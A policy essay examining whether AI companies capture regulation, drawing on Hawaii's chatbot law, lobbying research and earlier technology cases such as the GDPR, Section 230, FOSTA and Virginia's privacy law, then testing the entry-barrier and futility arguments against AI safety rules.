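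Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona. Neither Google nor the sponsors answered Transformer's questions about Google's part in writing them. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, an industry group that includes Google and OpenAI, had not seen a model bill but said Google was "consistent on what they want to see" in each provision. Similar wording in six states suggests a common source but doesn't prove that Google was the source.

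*Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs* (Tolentino, 2026), a file of written testimony for a hearing on 10 February, includes eight changes that Google wanted in Hawaii's AI bill, SB 3001. The governor signed the final version, *A Bill for an Act Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (Hawaii State Legislature, 2026), on 14 July.

| Google's request in February | The law in July |
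|---|---|
| Reminders that the chatbot is AI every three hours, instead of every hour | Hourly for minors, unless a disclaimer stays on the screen |
| No separate protocol for preventing suicidal content | Requires a protocol for responding to suicidal users, and yearly reports on measures against promoting suicide |
| Removal of two provisions that Google called unclear | Omits two warnings to users, apparently the same provisions |
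| Guaranteed parental controls only for children under 16 | Controls for the parents of all minors |
| No lawsuits by private individuals | No lawsuits by private individuals |
| Coverage only of people with accounts | Coverage only of people with accounts |
| Exclusion of chatbots built into other products | No such exclusion, but the law covers only "AI companions" |
| A year to prepare | Took effect on signing |

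Google did better at first than this table suggests. After the February hearing, the Senate committees changed the reminders from hourly to every three hours and deleted the suicide-content protocol. The committees explained in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 2388* that the bill had duplicative and vague provisions and should match other states' laws. Google had made the same arguments and had also called the protocol "duplicative". The timing and wording are fairly good evidence that its testimony mattered. But legislators could have taken the three-hour interval from California and New York, and they later restored the hourly reminders.

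The state attorney general's office recommended the change that youth campaigners disliked most. The original bill would have stopped chatbots from simulating romance or emotional dependence with minors. The office recommended deleting these limits because they were vague and might violate the First Amendment, and they were gone by March. Google told the committees that it supported the limits, but someone who knew only that Google had lobbied on the bill and that the bill was then weakened could easily have blamed Google.

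Industry's clearest success concerned data. Tolentino, a lawyer in the state's consumer-protection office, had asked for limits on the personal information chatbots collect. The Senate added such limits and restricted the use of personal data for targeted advertising. TechNet and NetChoice, trade associations that both have Google as a member, objected in testimony for a March hearing that these provisions belonged in a general privacy law (filed with Hayashi, 2026). The House committee's report says it then removed requirements on data collection and use (Hawaii State Legislature, 2026), and the final law has none.

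The law's narrower scope may matter more than any single deletion. A system counts as an AI companion only if it remembers past conversations to keep the user engaged, asks unprompted emotional questions, and sustains a dialogue about personal matters. The law does not cover a chatbot that does only two of these. Google had asked for a different exclusion, and wireless companies had wanted their customer-service bots left out, so the new definition cannot be attributed to any one company.

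The law also benefited any company that sells access to its models. A small AI business, Aidgentic, had testified that firms like itself shouldn't have to answer for flaws in models made by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The final version instead protects a model's developer from liability under the law when another company turns the model into a companion. None of Google's eight requests mentioned this protection, but it would plainly suit Google.

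The ban on private lawsuits is the change most likely to hurt the public. If a companion chatbot encouraged a child to self-harm, the family could still sue for ordinary negligence, but it could not use a breach of the new law to support its case and would have to rely on the state to enforce that law. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI transparency, testified that California, Washington and Oregon allow private suits under their chatbot laws, and that technology companies had been neutral on the question there. Families in Hawaii therefore have a weaker remedy than families in those states. There is good evidence that Google contributed to the ban, because it asked for the change in writing, but legislators often prefer public enforcement for their own reasons.

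Campaigners disagreed about whether Colorado's final chatbot law was weak. Murray reports in *New Colorado law limits AI chatbot interactions with kids* that some advocates thought it did not go far enough, but Healthier Colorado's *Governor Polis Signs Bill to Protect Users from Harms of Conversational AI* (2026) calls it the strongest law of its kind in the country. This disagreement makes it harder to give a clear account of what the public interest requires, which is Carpenter and Moss's first condition for proving capture.

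### Why blocking a law is easier

AI companies have also lost some of their most expensive fights. Several large developers and their investors made federal preemption their main aim in 2025, but Congress rejected it twice. The Trump administration, which wants preemption, has asked Congress to leave state child-safety laws alone, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). Lobbying money is less effective against parents whose children have been hurt, because few politicians want to vote against them.

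Political scientists find that such defeats are common. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed a random sample of 98 federal lobbying issues, so that famous fights would not dominate. The side with more money did not reliably win. Policy had not changed after four years on about six in ten of the issues, so the side defending existing policy usually got what it wanted.

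Amy McKay's *Negative Lobbying and Policy Outcomes* (2012) used older interviews with Washington lobbyists to estimate that a proposal needed about three and a half lobbyists in favour to offset one against. The figure may not hold for AI, but opponents of AI bills still have an advantage because a bill must survive committees, votes in two chambers and a possible veto, and they can defeat it at any one of these stages.

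Suppose a bill must pass five stages and has an 80% chance at each, so its overall chance is about 33%. If opponents cut its chance at one stage to 40%, the overall chance falls to about 16%. If supporters instead make one stage certain, the overall chance rises only to about 41%.

The pattern may differ at agencies, which can act without a new vote in Congress. Tran and colleagues review research showing that comments influence federal rules and that businesses have disproportionate influence. But they also cite a 2026 study of 854 rules, in which Alexander Love found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change in the binding text. Agencies often mention a wealthy commenter's argument to reject it, perhaps because a judge may later ask whether they considered it. A company whose comment appears in the final document may therefore not have affected the rule.

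Lobbying can be a good investment even if it rarely changes the outcome. In a 2016 study of American energy legislation, the economist Karam Kang estimated that lobbying had a very small effect on whether a policy passed, yet gave companies an average return of more than 130%. If a liability bill would cost an AI developer $100 million a year, a $1 million campaign that reduced its chance of passing by two percentage points would save the company $2 million on average in the first year alone, even though the outcome would have been the same without the campaign in 98 cases out of 100.

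This makes the companies' spending and their frequent failures less surprising. It also fits much of the record on AI. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 and the European Commission withdrew its AI liability proposal, as large developers or their trade associations had wanted. Illinois did not pass the immunity bill that OpenAI supported, and Congress has not replaced the states' laws. These are prominent cases and may not be typical, and they exclude any bill that nobody introduced for fear of a super PAC. Once a law passes, its supporters gain the advantage of defending existing policy. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are now the status quo in California and New York, so companies that want to remove them have to win at every stage.

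## What earlier regulation of technology firms shows about capture

Most AI laws are too new to show who gains from them. Governments have regulated technology firms on privacy, online speech and competition for much longer, so researchers can compare what large firms lobbied for with how they fared afterwards.

### Europe's privacy law

When the European Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012, large American technology firms tried to weaken it. *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation* (Rossi, 2018) describes how they hired Brussels insiders. Erika Mann, who led Facebook's team, had been a member of the European Parliament for 15 years. Computer Weekly's *Facebook asked George Osborne to influence EU data protection law* reports, based on internal documents, that Facebook also sought the support of the British chancellor at Davos in 2013.

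The campaign went well at first. Open Rights Group's *LobbyPlag brief* (2020) found that 23–25% of the amendments proposed by each of three British members of the Parliament contained text from lobbying papers. Some members had copied whole amendments from Amazon, the American Chamber of Commerce or the trade association DigitalEurope. Proposed amendments do not always pass, but Rossi thinks the Parliament was heading towards a much weaker law.

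After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American electronic surveillance in June 2013, newspaper coverage of internet privacy tripled in the EU's five largest countries, by Rossi's count. The Parliament voted for a strong text in March 2014. The Commission had proposed fines of up to 2% of a company's worldwide revenue, but the final law allows up to 4%. Rossi explains the reversal with the political scientist Pepper Culpepper's theory that business has most influence over technical subjects that voters ignore and loses it when they start paying attention.

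Businesses were divided over the GDPR. *Choosing lobbying sides* (Atikcan and Chalmers, 2018) found that finance and retail firms had the strongest reasons to oppose it, while a large and varied group of firms with more lobbying power supported it. According to Good Authority, a political science site, European companies had generally seen the GDPR as a modernisation until American lobbyists persuaded them that they could use it to cut their costs. Google and Facebook, the firms most often accused of benefiting from the GDPR, were among those that lobbied to weaken it.

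### Who gained from the GDPR

The best-known evidence that they benefited concerns the companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) repeatedly scanned more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, through a connection that appeared to come from France. A week after enforcement began on 25 May, the average site had cut its number of suppliers by about 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4.

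The sites mostly dropped small suppliers. When a site that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's dropped one of them, it kept Google's 98.9% of the time. In similar cases in social media, sites kept Facebook 87% of the time. Site owners may have thought the large suppliers were better, or less likely to get them into legal trouble.

Johnson and colleagues measured the effect on the whole market with an index that adds up the squares of firms' percentage shares. Ten equal firms score 1,000, and two equal firms score 5,000. The index rose 17%, from 146 to 171, which is a large increase, though the market was still far from concentrated. In advertising, it rose 25%. The index measures only shares, so Google could have gained market share while serving fewer websites than before.

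Most of the change had disappeared by the end of the year. The number of suppliers and the overall index both returned to about their earlier levels, though advertising remained 6% more concentrated. Regulators had done little to enforce the law in 2018 and did not fine a website or supplier in this industry until December 2020. Johnson and colleagues warn that their later figures are less reliable, because the number of suppliers had been growing before the law and they had no clean comparison group.

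Other research suggests that the GDPR's effect on tracking outlasted 2018. Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2026) followed websites for 32 months, to December 2019, and compared EU publishers with others that the law did not cover. Tracking grew in both groups, but EU publishers ended up with about four fewer trackers each than they would otherwise have had, a reduction of 15%. The recovery that Johnson and colleagues saw may therefore have been ordinary growth that hid a lasting effect. Johnson and colleagues found the most persistent decline in advertising, whereas Miller and colleagues found little effect on advertising trackers.

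The evidence is less clear on whether the market stayed more concentrated. Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, followed 110,000 websites for 18 months and found that most suppliers lost market share while Google gained it. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found that the law had made little difference to who tracked users in phone apps, where Google and Facebook were dominant both before and after it. A 2026 review, *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, concludes that the law left the structure of the tracking industry largely intact and may have made it more concentrated.

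*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. It concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of them and halved the number of new ones. Using a model of the market, the paper estimated that the regulation would eventually reduce the benefit people get from apps by about a third.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of those apps itself. The company had announced in December 2017 that it would delete outdated apps, and had also begun removing apps that broke its privacy rules. Google's store lost more than 116,000 apps in one day in March 2018, two months before GDPR enforcement began. Apple's store, which had always cleared out old apps, shrank by only about 3% in the quarter after the law took effect. Europe produced less than 18%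 of the Google store's revenue, so a European law was unlikely to make a third of the world's apps unprofitable.

The reply greatly weakens the estimate of how many apps the GDPR drove out. It has less effect on the finding about new apps, although Google had also tightened its checks on those. The Oxford researchers accept that the law may have made some apps unviable.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) has a better comparison group, because it compares European firms with similar American ones. It uses seven years of records from a large cloud-computing company on tens of thousands of its customers. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms stored 26% less data than the American firms and used 15% less computing power. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the law raised the cost of data by 22% on average, and by less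 for larger firms.

Data is a small part of most firms' costs, so total production costs rose by only 0.6% in software and 0.1% in manufacturing. The study left out multinationals such as Google, so it doesn't show how the very largest firms fared. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022) did include large technology companies and found them relatively unaffected, while small ones suffered almost twice the average loss of profit. None of these estimates includes the value of the privacy people gained. *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023) reviews the wider literature and finds mostly harm to firms, along with some measurable improvements in privacy.

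*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that Stigler's theory has an "uncomfortable fit" with this evidence. The theory fits only partly because the companies that gained market share had tried to weaken the law, and their gain was incidental. Regulators have also imposed very large fines on them, including one of €1.2 billion on Meta in 2023.

Facebook came to favor the GDPR after it had paid to comply. In a 2019 newspaper essay, Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said it would be good for the internet if more countries adopted similar rules. Like the textile firms that stopped objecting to cotton-dust limits, Facebook might have wanted to impose on others a cost it had already met. It might also have wanted one set of rules worldwide, or goodwill after the scandal in which the consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on millions of its users. By 2024 the company,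 now called Meta, was complaining that the same law held back its AI models in Europe.

### The privacy law that Europe abandoned

The ePrivacy Regulation, aproposed companion law, is a better candidate for capture. The Commission proposed it in January 2017 to set stricter rules for cookies and the confidentiality of online messages. National governments took four years to agree on a position, which Social Europe's *Facebook Files and ePrivacy lobbying expose the power of Big Tech* describes as full of loopholes for the industry. In its February 2025 work programme, the Commission announced that it would withdraw both this proposal and the AI Liability Directive.

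In an antitrust case, several American states quoted an internal 2019 memo in which Google claimed to have succeeded in slowing the regulation and to have worked behind the scenes with other firms to do so. The memo is much stronger evidence of intent than a lobbying budget is, but it is weaker evidence that the lobbying worked, because employees have reasons to exaggerate their success to their managers. Governments were also disagreeing over whether telephone companies should keep records for the police, which could explain some of the delay. The episode still comes close to corrosive capture.

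### Immunity for websites

In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory message because it moderated its message boards and so resembled a publisher. Under that ruling, a service that removed nothing would have been safer. Congress responded in 1996, with the industry's support, by passing Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which gave websites immunity by not treating them as the publishers of what their users write.

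The protection is broad. In 1997 an appeals court applied it to the internet provider AOL, after a man sued the company for being slow to remove false advertisements that an anonymous user had posted under his name. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) points out that the protection is also specific to the internet. A newspaper that prints a reader's defamatory letter may have to pay damages, while a website that publishes the same words as a user's comment does not.

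Large technology firms have long defended Section 230, which has saved them a great deal of money. But it was never a barrier to entry. Google and Facebook were founded after it passed, in 1998 and 2004, and both grew under its protection. A hobbyist who runs a small forum arguably needs it more than they do, since one lawsuit could end the forum. There is also little evidence that Congress acted against what it saw as the public interest, because the law's sponsors wanted websites to moderate without fear of being sued.

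The argument for corrosive capture is stronger for the years since then. If immunity now protects companies that ignore serious harm, and their lobbying has stopped Congress from narrowing it, the public is worse off. But many defenders of free speech want to keep the law for their own reasons, and legislators who dislike it disagree about whether websites remove too little content or too much.

### Facebook supports an exception

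Congress made one significant exception. The classified-advertising site Backpage had used Section 230 to defeat lawsuits by girls whom traffickers had advertised there. In 2017 senators proposed letting victims and state prosecutors pursue websites that knowingly assisted sex trafficking, in a bill that became the law known as FOSTA. The Internet Association, whose members included Google and Facebook, opposed the bill in August but supported it in November, after the sponsors narrowed the definition of assistance. Facebook's chief operating officer also endorsed the new version.

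Small sites found the law harder to comply with. Craigslist closed its personal advertisements in March 2018, two days after the Senate passed FOSTA, because it didn't want to risk the rest of its business. Facebook had thousands of moderators and could check more posts. In May it announced a dating service, less than three weeks after the president signed the law. The public seems to have gained little. Congress's auditors reported in 2021 that federal prosecutors had used the new criminal offence only once.

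This record looks more like entry-barrier capture than the GDPR's does, because large firms supported a rule that hurt smaller competitors and did little for the public. The capture argument is weakest on causation, because the bill already had wide support when Facebook changed its mind, and it passed the Senate by 97 votes to 2. Congress was also investigating Facebook that autumn over Russian election propaganda, so it was a bad time to oppose a bill against child trafficking. Facebook may have accepted a law it expected to pass anyway, after getting the wording improved. No public evidence connects its support to its plans for a dating service.

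Facebook went further in March 2021, when Zuckerberg proposed to Congress that large platforms should keep their immunity only if they had adequate systems for finding and removing illegal content. A platform with such systems would not be liable for individual posts they missed. Facebook said that year that it had about 40,000 people working on safety and security, so it could expect to qualify. A new competitor would have had to build a similar system or risk lawsuits that Facebook would avoid.

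Zuckerberg suggested that an independent body could define an adequate system, and he allowed for smaller firms by suggesting that the standard could vary with a platform's size. A company trying to exclude start-ups would have left out this allowance, unless it thought the bill couldn't pass without it. The proposal would still have protected Facebook against legislators who wanted to abolish the immunity. Congress adopted nothing like it, so the proposal was at most an unsuccessful attempt at capture.

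OpenAI's support for SB 3444 in Illinois followed much the same pattern, since that bill also offered immunity in return for measures the company had largely taken already. The bill was more generous in one respect, because it would have covered a developer whose carelessness helped cause a catastrophe. Facebook wanted protection when an adequate system missed a post.

### Privacy laws in American states

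In California, the property developer Alastair Mactaggart paid to put a strict privacy law before the voters in 2018. Legislators would have found a law passed that way very hard to amend, so they hurriedly passed their own, the California Consumer Privacy Act, to persuade him to withdraw his. Dickinson argues that the industry set out to shape this law rather than block it, and obtained favourable definitions and exceptions. In one important change, the legislature let people sue only over certain data breaches, where Mactaggart's version would have let them sue over any violation.

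Dickinson treats the California law as an example of how regulation entrenches large firms, which can absorb the cost of compliance more easily. That is probably true of mid-sized companies. The smallest were exempt, because the law applied only to businesses that had more than $25 million in revenue, held data on at least 50,000 people, or made most of their money by selling data. Dickinson also accepts that the law gave Californians meaningful new rights. It is easier to show that industry weakened the law than that it used the law against competitors.

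Virginia passed a privacy law in 2021 that Amazon had drafted, according to a Reuters investigation. The senator who introduced it reportedly received the text from an Amazon lobbyist. The law lets people in Virginia ask a company for their data, have it deleted, and opt out of targeted advertising. If a company refuses, only the attorney general can sue, and must first give the company 30 days to fix the problem. Several other states then used Virginia's law as a model.

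About 20 states now have general privacy laws, but none gives people a general right to sue over violations. In 2024, Vermont's legislature passed one that would have allowed some private lawsuits, but the governor vetoed it. Companies care so much about private lawsuits because they can be expensive. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one over facial recognition under Illinois's older biometric data law. Virginia's general privacy law sets a maximum penalty of $7,500 per violation, and a company that corrects the violation in time pays nothing.

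A legislator could also reasonably oppose private lawsuits because of the sums companies might owe, without any influence from Amazon. The restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion under the Illinois law because employees had scanned their fingerprints to use its computers. Illinois later limited such claims.

Virginia's law is nonetheless the strongest case of corrosive capture among those that passed. Amazon wrote the text, legislators adopted much of it, and the law protects people less than an obvious alternative would have. But Virginia might not have passed anything stronger. A similar bill in Washington State failed repeatedly because legislators couldn't agree on private lawsuits, and residents had no general privacy law for several years. If the realistic alternative in Virginia was also no law, Amazon's bill left people somewhat better off.

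### A law aimed at the largest firms

The EU's Digital Markets Act, which took full effect in March 2024, regulates only large companies, so it does not raise the usual worry that rules will burden their small competitors. It covers "gatekeepers", companies with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and either a market value of at least €75 billion or yearly European revenue of at least €7.5 billion. Gatekeepers may not favour their own services in search results, for example, and must let people install apps from other stores. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide revenue.

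Google and Apple both opposed the EU's Digital Markets Act. A leaked Google plan from 2020 described how to build opposition to the EU's new digital rules, partly by undermining the commissioner responsible, and Google's chief executive later apologised to him. Apple asked the EU to repeal the act in 2025, a few months after the EU fined it €500 million.

Rivals have gained less than the act's supporters hoped. To comply, Google removed the link to Google Maps from its European search pages. *Is Competition Only One Click Away* (2026) found that people searched for Google Maps and went there anyway. Visits to Google Maps did not change significantly, and Bing Maps gained nothing. This isn't evidence of capture, because a law can also fail when customers prefer the dominant product.

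A more demanding test began in July 2026, when the Commission ordered Google to share search data with competing search engines and AI chatbots. According to PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries from EU rivals*, the Commission rejected Google's proposals to exclude chatbots, limit access to three years, charge according to the data's value, and anonymise the data by a method that removed almost every rare search. Google's privacy concern had some basis, because rare searches can identify people, but its method would have made the data almost useless to competitors.

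This order could help some of the companies accused of capturing AI regulation. As a newcomer in search, OpenAI has reason to favour open access to data, but as an incumbent in chatbots it has reason to guard its own. Its support for a rule may therefore depend on whether it is the newcomer or the incumbent in the market affected.

### A cap on liability for nuclear power

The best example of an industry that openly asked for regulation and limited liability together is nuclear power rather than computing. In the 1950s the US government wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations. Reactor makers and electricity companies said they would not risk it, because one accident could bankrupt them and insurers would cover only $60 million per plant. A 1957 government study estimated that the worst accident could cause $7 billion in property damage.

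Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. It added $500 million of government cover to the $60 million that insurers offered nuclear plant operators, and capped total liability for an accident at $560 million, or 8% of the damage in the government's worst-case estimate. In return, operators had to carry insurance and accept close federal regulation. A pool funded by operators has since replaced most of the government's share, and about $16 billion is now available to victims.

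The liability cap was not a barrier to entry, since it protected every licensed operator and its suppliers. Whether it was corrosive depends on what the public got for carrying the remaining risk. A federal judge found in the 1970s that two plants in the Carolinas would probably not have been built without the cap, and the Supreme Court relied on that finding when it upheld the act in 1978. Estimates of the subsidy range from about $600,000 a year per reactor to more than $20 million, because nobody knows how likely a very large accident is. Congress made the bargain in public and for its own purpose, so capture is a poor description of the original act.

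The cap has lasted far longer than its first supporters said it would. Congress set it to expire after ten years, by which time insurers were supposed to have learned enough to cover the industry themselves. Congress has repeatedly renewed the act since then, most recently until 2065.

### Sorting the cases

| Case | What large firms wanted | Who gained | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Many American firms wanted a weaker law | Google and Facebook gained market share, at least for a time | Incidental gain |
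| ePrivacy Regulation | Delay | Firms that track people online | Probably corrosive capture |
| Section 230 | Immunity | Websites of every size | No capture in 1996, disputed since |
| FOSTA | First no law, then a narrower one | Large platforms, compared with small ones | Incidental gain, with some signs of entry-barrier capture |
| Facebook's 2021 proposal | Immunity for firms with adequate systems | Nobody, since Congress did not adopt it | At most, attempted entry-barrier capture |
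| Virginia's privacy law | Rights without private lawsuits | Companies that hold personal data | Strongest case of corrosive capture in a law that passed |
| Digital Markets Act | No law, or a weaker one | Competitors, so far only a little | No capture |
| Price-Anderson Act | A cap on liability | Nuclear operators and their suppliers | Open subsidy, not capture |

None of these is a proven case of entry-barrier capture. That agrees with Moss and Carpenter's view that industries now press for less regulation more often than for more. But these are all famous disputes, and a barrier to entry might be easier to find in a technical standard that no journalist has investigated.

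### What carries over to AI

The GDPR is the strongest example for opponents of AI regulation, but it covers a wider range of companies than many AI laws do. It applies to a village shop with a mailing list as well as to Google, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act place their main duties only on large developers. The GDPR is more comparable to California's law on training data, which has no exemption for small companies.

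Small AI developers could still lose customers under a law that exempts them. The websites that dropped small suppliers in 2018 were deciding which suppliers they could trust not to expose them to legal risk. A hospital that might be liable for an AI system's mistakes could likewise prefer a well-known developer with a large legal department, even if a start-up's system were just as good. Certification that small developers could afford and clear rules on which mistakes are the developer's responsibility would reduce this advantage.

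Data rules may also raise costs more for AI developers than for software firms. If data made up 20% of a developer's costs, a 22% rise in the price of data would raise total costs by 4.4%, about seven times the increase Demirer and colleagues found for software firms. That would hurt large and small developers alike unless the large ones already had the data or could buy it more cheaply.

The nuclear comparison is weakest on whether companies need liability protection before they will invest, which is central to the case for immunity. Congress capped liability for nuclear accidents in the Price-Anderson Act because companies refused to build reactors without a cap. AI developers have spent hundreds of billions of dollars without one, so a cap would subsidize investment that is already happening. A cap might still make sense for some unusually risky and valuable use of AI that no company would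 otherwise attempt, but the history of Price-Anderson suggests it would be hard to remove later.

Whether technology firms get what they want from a law may depend more on public attention than on the law's subject. They lost control of the GDPR when privacy became front-page news, and got much of what they wanted in Virginia, where few people were paying attention. A proposal in Illinois for immunity for mass-casualty disasters attracted publicity and failed. Voters are much less likely to notice who certifies a model's evaluators, how a statute defines personal data, or whether an injured person can use a breach of the law in court. *Shifting battlegrounds* (2026), a study of lobbying documents from two GDPR consultations, found that firms first tried to influence what the law would cover. A developer that wanted to weaken an AI law without attracting attention would probably do the same.

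## The capture argument against AI regulation, premise by premise

Opponents of AI regulation use the idea of capture in two arguments. In the entry-barrier version, safety rules would protect the largest developers from competition. In the futility version, companies would control whoever enforces the rules, so the public would get no protection. The two arguments are compatible but need different evidence.

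### The case that rules would shut out rivals

In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" model to AI. In his version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear the technology, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money in a government-approved cartel, safe from start-ups and open-source software. He cited banking reform as a precedent. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", but the biggest banks then grew bigger.

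In October 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture. He wrote that if their warnings succeeded, a few companies would control AI. Two years later, David Sacks said Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving his White House post, according to Fortune (2026).

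The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a milder version of the argument. It accepts that many safety campaigners are sincere, but thinks their alliance with established firms produces the same rules that industry lobbying would. It suggests that these firms would welcome some protection from competition. By its account, the price of AI models of a given quality has fallen by about 80% since 2023, and the lead has passed between five or six companies.

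The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, and he urges caution. Carney thinks, in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (2026), that big business doesn't need to capture the regulations because it originated them. This is close to Stigler's original claim that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves.

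Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. Large developers ask for regulation.
2. They ask because it would burden their rivals more than themselves.
3. It would in fact burden their rivals more.
4. The harm from weaker competition would outweigh the protection.
5. Legislators should therefore reject the rules.

Whether legislators should pass a rule depends on what it would do, and companies' requests and motives matter only as clues to those effects. Legislators should reject a rule that would badly hurt small firms and protect nobody, even if every large developer opposes it, and pass one that would save many lives with little harm to competition, even if a company wants it for selfish reasons.

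### Whether large developers ask for regulation

In May 2023, a few weeks before Andreessen's essay, Sam Altman asked a Senate committee for a new agency to license the most powerful models. In May 2025, he told senators that requiring developers to get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous.

Anthropic moved in the opposite direction. Its chief executive, Amodei, had supported disclosure laws, but in June 2026 he asked in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Outside experts would test every model above a threshold of computing power, and the government could block dangerous ones.

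The other large developers have mostly opposed state safety bills or asked for changes that would cost them less. So the claim that large developers ask for regulation is much truer of Anthropic than of the rest. This is a problem for the capture argument, because a barrier to entry would protect every incumbent, so they should all want it. A wish to let Anthropic take the political risk could explain silence from the others, but not why some of them, or their executives, have paid for campaigns against the rules.

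### Whether they ask in order to hurt rivals

*Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026) argues that Anthropic can't afford to lose its place in an "effective oligopoly" unless its revenue keeps accelerating. Amodei answered this kind of charge in an August 2026 post reproduced by the newsletter The Code. He wrote that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow the leading companies and help smaller competitors. He cited SB 53, which exempts companies below $500 million in revenue from its main duties, and Anthropic's preference for more rigorous tests of the most advanced models.

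SB 53 supports Amodei's answer as far as start-ups are concerned. But Anthropic might still want to burden other large developers, or might have decided that a bill couldn't pass without an exemption.

A commentary in the Washington Examiner accuses Anthropic of trying to keep competitors from catching up by endorsing liability, disclosure laws and limits on chip exports. Liability usually costs rich firms more than poor ones, and the main disclosure laws spare small developers. The chip controls fit the accusation better because they make computing power scarcer for Chinese competitors and cost Anthropic almost nothing. Anthropic says it supports them for national security reasons, and many officials with no stake in the company agree. In *Anthropic Armageddon*, policy adviser Eric Miller argues that the controls backfired because Beijing responded by spending billions on its own chip industry.

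Motives are useful evidence when nobody can see a rule's effects directly. Suppose half of all proposed rules would hurt small rivals, and a company backs 60% of those and 30% of the rest. Its support for a rule then raises the chance that the rule would hurt small rivals from 50% to 67%. That is a good reason to read the bill carefully, but an exemption for small firms in the bill's text is much stronger evidence than the company's support.

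### Whether small rivals would carry more of the burden

Laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act put little direct burden on a typical start-up, but their critics can still point to mid-sized companies. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 0.8% of revenue for a developer earning $600 million and 0.01% for one earning $50 billion. The smaller company's burden is about 80 times heavier relative to its revenue, though the company would probably survive.

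A threshold can also come to cover smaller firms without anyone amending it. If the price of computing power falls by 30% a year, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost about $17 million in five years. A rule that covers every model trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power would then apply to much poorer companies. Legislators can avoid this by adding a minimum revenue or training cost, as California did in both its bills.

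Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have a more serious complaint. A company that sells access to its model can watch for misuse, correct faults or switch the model off. A developer can't do any of this once people have downloaded its model, so a general duty to prevent misuse could make publication too risky. LeCun claimed in November 2025 that people were using dubious studies to scare legislators into regulating open-source models out of existence.

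The final version of SB 1047 partly addressed the problem by requiring a shutdown mechanism only for copies that the developer controlled. But the developer would still have been responsible for dangerous versions that other people made cheaply from its model, which was one reason Meta opposed the bill. SB 53 does not impose that responsibility, and an open-weight developer can comply with it by publishing documents and reporting incidents.

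There is also a safety reason to treat open-weight models differently, because nobody can recall a downloaded model that turns out to help people make weapons. A rule requiring developers to test for this before publication would burden open-weight companies more because of that danger, not because of their size. One of those companies, Meta, is among the richest in the world. The claim that regulation burdens smaller rivals is therefore right about some possible rules but mostly wrong about the state safety laws that have passed.

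### Whether weaker competition would do more harm than the danger

Suppose a testing rule drives out enough competitors to cost customers $2 billion a year in higher prices. If it also cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.5%, it prevents $5 billion of expected harm a year, so it is worth having. If it instead cuts the chance from 0.1% to 0.05%, it prevents $500 million of expected harm a year and isn't worth the cost.

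People who agree completely about capture can therefore disagree about the rule, because their estimates of AI's dangers don't depend on who lobbied for what. Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error, so for him the rule has little benefit to offset the loss of competition. Amodei expects serious dangers within months.

Anyone who rejects regulation also has to say what would reduce the danger instead. The R Street Institute recommends "private ordering", in which voluntary standards bodies, insurers and companies similar to credit-rating agencies compete to set rules that customers trust. But banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate mortgage-backed securities, and the agencies gave top grades to many that collapsed before and during the 2008 crisis. Insurers have better incentives because they lose money when accidents happen, but a developer needs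 little liability insurance if the law seldom makes it pay for harm. Private ordering would also do little for bystanders, who aren't customers of the developer or the rule-maker.

Even then, legislators may do better to amend a rule than to reject it, for example by paying for audits that small firms can't afford.

### The case that regulators always lose

The radio host Erick Erickson makes the futility argument in *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026). He writes that a company unable to repeal a law takes control of the people who enforce it. His example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which Stigler also used.

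In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2024) doubts that governments have adequate incentives to manage AI's risks. In the discussion that followed, he argued that firms can be better at planning for the future. His example was a farmer about to retire, who won't ruin the soil because the farm would then sell for less, while a politician about to leave office has no similar asset to sell. Tabarrok accepts that firms' incentives are also badly wrong in important ways. The farm example leaves out harm to strangers, which is the main problem with AI. Buyers pay more for good soil, but investors have no financial reason to pay more for a developer that protects bystanders unless the law or public anger would make the company pay for harming them.

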